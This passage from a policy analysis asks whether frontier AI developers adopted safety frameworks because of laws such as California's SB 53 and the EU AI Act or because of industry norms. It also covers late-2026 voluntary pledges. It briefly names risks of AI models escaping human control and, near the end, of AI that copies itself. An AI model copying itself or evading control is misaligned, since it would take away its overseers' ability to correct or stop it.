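California has also shown that it is willing to sue a frontier developer. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)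 reports that he also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

If that argument succeeds, companies will have to be more careful about their public promises, including those in safety frameworks. That would give adopters more reason to follow their frameworks, but it would also give holdouts more reason not to publish one unless the law requires it.

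### What Europe and other states require

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. The developer does not generally have to publish the full framework. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the same difference applies to reports on individual models, which are public in California but go to regulators in the European Union.

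Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's obligations are binding, so Meta must show that it complies in some other way. The European authorities have been able to enforce those obligations since August 2026.

European law can increase the number of companies that have a framework without increasing the number of adopters, because a company counts as an adopter only if it has published its framework. If only the AI Office has seen a framework, as may be the case with Mistral's, that framework can't put pressure on other companies.

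New York's RAISE Act, which CSIS groups with California's law as centred on frameworks, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have also considered a bill on the subject, SB 315. Both came too late to explain why companies published frameworks around the Paris deadline. They could have influenced later revisions if companies were preparing for them, but California's law already required large developers to have a framework.

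### Which holdouts the laws reach

To be covered by California's requirement to publish a framework, a holdout would need both a large enough model and enough revenue. The size of the training run is the harder test for many companies. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a small piece of text), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50 trillion tokens, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each one. The total is 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning would add to this, but the total would have to more than triple to reach California's limit.

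The European test covers more models. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that offered the model in this example in both Europe and California would have obligations under the AI Act but none under SB 53, regardless of its revenue.

| Holdout | California's framework requirement | European obligations |
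|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Has enough revenue, so coverage depends on the size of its training runs | Apply if it offers a model with systemic risk in the European Union |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Applies only if the company passes both tests | The same |
| Mistral | Applies only if the company passes both tests | Apply if one of its models poses a systemic risk, and it has signed the code |
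| New American laboratories, such as Safe Superintelligence | Does not apply while revenue is below $500 million, even if the model is large enough | Apply if the laboratory offers a model with systemic risk in the European Union |

Outsiders can't always tell whether a company passes these tests, because developers seldom publish the size of their training runs and private companies often don't disclose their revenue. The Chinese developers most exposed to California's law are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which all have far more than $500 million in revenue.

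Some Chinese developers have come within months of the American frontier despite having less access to computing power. A company that does this with a smaller training run may stay below California's compute threshold and still release a model that people could use for a serious cyberattack. The law would also be hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in California. People in the state could download the company's open weights, but the state would have little to seize if the company ignored a fine.

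The law applies much more strongly to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, American companies that train some of the largest models and already had frameworks. The Future of Life Institute credits these five with fuller frameworks, while the other four companies in its index have published none. The split between companies that revised a framework and those that never adopted one therefore roughly matches the reach of American law.

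This supports the legal explanation, but less strongly than it seems to. All five had published a framework, at least in draft, before California passed SB 53, so the law cannot have caused the original division between the two groups. The five companies also have more staff than most developers and some of the most capable models, and either could lead a company to revise its framework. Cohere, Naver and Magic had not revised theirs by late 2025, which might suggest that companies under less legal pressure do less, but SB 53 had not yet taken effect.

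The laboratories in the last row of the table would be a better test. California law requires a developer with a very large model and little revenue to report on the model, but not to publish a framework. If several such companies published one anyway, that would be good evidence that developers now expect frameworks of each other. The twelve adopters METR listed in June 2026 did not include Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab, though either may still be too far from releasing a frontier model to be a fair test.

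### Why Meta, xAI and Anthropic revised their documents

The introduction to Meta's first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, describes it as in line with the Seoul commitments, which Meta had signed in May 2024. The publication dates also suggest that Meta published the framework to fulfill those commitments.

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, opens with the company's plan to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which it says will require reliable and secure AI. Meta announced the framework on 8 April 2026, alongside its safety report on Muse Spark, and argued that safety measures must keep pace with more advanced models. By Meta's account, it revised the framework because its models were improving.

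The timing allows for other explanations. California's SB 53 had been in force for just over three months, and European enforcement was less than four months away. SB 53 would also lead a large developer to publish a framework together with a report on a new model, since the report must include risk assessments carried out under the framework. But a company launching an important model might do this without a law, to reassure customers.

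Meta's new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European code has a fourth category, harmful manipulation, which Meta does not list. Meta would probably have included it if it had written the framework mainly for Europe, so California's law is the more plausible legal influence. The omission is also consistent with Meta's refusal to sign the code. Meta could also have taken loss of control from its rivals' frameworks, several of which already covered it.

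Meta refused to sign the code but still faced legal pressure, because California's law applied to it. Its actions are best explained by the combination of a new model, a law that required a framework, and an existing framework that no longer suited the company.

xAI's revisions follow the law more closely. Its overdue final framework appeared on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the European obligations took effect. The next version, in December, came just before SB 53 took effect, and xAI stated that it complied with that law. In June 2026 xAI adopted the European code's four categories of risk, having signed the chapter that contains them.

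xAI has also gone to court to avoid other disclosure rules. At the end of 2025 it sued to block a Californian law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. According to National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026), xAI argued that the law would give competitors its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. In April 2026 it sued again, over a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), a law firm's account, describes a similar objection to compelled disclosure among its arguments. Neither lawsuit challenges SB 53.

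xAI is fighting two other disclosure laws, so it is unlikely to have revised its framework simply because it thinks disclosure is right. More likely, SB 53 required less of it than those laws do. A description of how xAI manages risk reveals little to a competitor, especially after xAI removed the numbers, but a description of its training data might reveal something valuable.

Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. It describes how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of the content developed from practices it has followed for years, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy has guided its decisions since 2023. If so, the law led Anthropic to write the document, but the company was already following many of the practices in it.

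The separate document also lets Anthropic keep its legal obligations apart from its broader promises. In February 2026 it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its firmest commitment to pause, but it still used the compliance document to explain how it met California's law. A company with only one document would have to consider whether each ambitious promise in it could lead to a fine.

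These three cases fit a wider pattern. Since 2025, developers have added detail about risks, testing and internal use, all of which the new laws cover. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, which is in the European code, and its own internal use of models, which California's law, SB 53, covers. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause. SB 53 is mainly about transparency and leaves the decision to stop developing a model to the company.

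Developers influence one another, but that influence can weaken a norm as well as spread it. If pressure from other adopters had been the main cause of later adoption, we would expect companies to cite their rivals' stronger safeguards when they improved their own. They have more often cited rivals to explain why they might do less. SaferAI found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry.

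### Whether a law refutes the norm account

A defender of the norm account could reply that laws are part of how norms spread. Finnemore and Sikkink write that formal rules usually come before a cascade, but can also come after it begins. On this view, developers established in 2023 and 2024 that a responsible company has a safety framework, and legislators then wrote that norm into law, so the law would be a sign that the norm had succeeded.

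Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. California's SB 53 required companies to write and publish the kind of safety framework that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already been publishing for up to two years. SaferAI notes that legislation uses the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference. Anthropic also publicly supported SB 53 before it passed. An adopter that campaigns for a law puts pressure on its rivals, even if it never criticises them directly.

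The second half is easier to test, because Finnemore and Sikkink describe a case where formal rules covered only part of the world. In 1928 the countries of the Americas set up the Inter-American Commission of Women, the first intergovernmental agency for women's issues. After the tipping point around 1930, women's suffrage spread in similar ways in Latin America, which had such an institution, and in other regions, which did not. The institution may have helped, but the norm could spread without it.

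If safety frameworks were spreading in the same way, some developers outside the reach of the new laws should also have adopted them. The only one known to have published its first framework since March 2025 is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which offered it as an example for others. The comparison with suffrage is imperfect because there are far fewer developers than countries and less than two years have passed. But so far frameworks have developed mainly where a law requires them, and suffrage did not depend on institutions in this way.

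The law also works differently from the formal rules in the theory, which help a norm's supporters act together against violators. For example, the rules on chemical and biological weapons allowed states to maintain sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War. SB 53 lets California punish violators, and the AI Act lets European authorities do so, but neither gives other developers a role in disciplining a holdout. A company that publishes a framework to avoid a fine is therefore responding to a government rather than to peer pressure.

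Finnemore and Sikkink also expect states that are insecure about their reputation to accept new norms most eagerly. They cite research that found Japan more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it felt less secure as a political leader. If the same is true of AI developers, Z.ai should have been a likely adopter. It was seeking investors, and according to the Future of Life Institute it faced American allegations of military ties, which it denies. Publishing a framework would have been an easy way to look more trustworthy abroad, but Z.ai did not produce one. Perhaps it did not think a framework would change American minds, or cared more about its reputation with the Chinese government.

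Industry norms therefore explain where the laws came from better than they explain what companies did once the laws were on the way. Early adopters and the Seoul commitments made safety frameworks the obvious thing for a legislature to require. Since then, there has been more evidence of companies responding to legal obligations than to each other.

### New pledges by the same companies

Two new voluntary agreements in late 2026 gave developers another chance to bring in a holdout. The first was the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which some reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September.

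Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists four commitments:

- Each company will use internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team will check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
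- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them.

These commitments address one of the weakest parts of existing frameworks. SaferAI gave seven of the twelve adopters a score of zero for involving internal auditors. A company that carried out all four commitments would have better oversight than most frameworks now provide. But the commitments do not include publishing a framework or setting thresholds at which to stop.

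The agreement has no means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law later.

The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December, White House officials and the six companies agreed on some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have its board committee meet. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that nobody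 knows what would happen to a company that missed these dates.

The Seoul commitments also involved a government, a public promise and a date. But the White House both obtained the promises and met the companies again to set dates, whereas different governments hosted the Seoul and Paris summits. If all six finish at the end of December, that will again be better evidence of a deadline's effect than of peer pressure.

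The second agreement, the Dumfries House Principles, is named after the Scottish house where King Charles III met AI executives in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, organised the discussions that followed and launched the ten principles on 4 December. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) carries the launch statement, which describes the principles as a guide for judging choices and says they are not meant "to prescribe a regulatory system".

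The principles are broader than a safety framework. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* lists several of them: AI must serve people and the environment, it should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that they also call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, attacks on critical systems, and AI that copies itself. The principles do not require a company to report on what it does.

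Accounts differ on whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Freedom Bunker, which also lists Amazon among the companies involved, reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. LBC uses the words "agreed on". The safest reading seems to be that the companies agreed to the principles without formally signing them.

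| | White House Joint Commitment | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Developers named | Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon |
| Main request | Internal controls, audits and oversight by the board | Ten general principles for developing and using AI |
| Deadline | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |
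| Named developers without a safety framework | None | None |

The two agreements together name eight developers. All eight signed the Seoul commitments and have a framework, so neither agreement is known to have brought in a holdout. Both agreements may still improve how adopters behave, especially if the White House's auditors are independent and have access to the models.

The choice of participants explains part of this result. The White House dealt only with American companies, so a Chinese developer had no obvious way to join that agreement. The companies at Dumfries House came at the King's invitation. But the adopters do not appear to have tried to widen either group, whereas supporters of the land-mine ban sought more governments to join them.

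According to Freedom Bunker, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Because China belongs to the G20, the agreement could, through the Chinese government, reach developers that neither of the 2026 pledges did.
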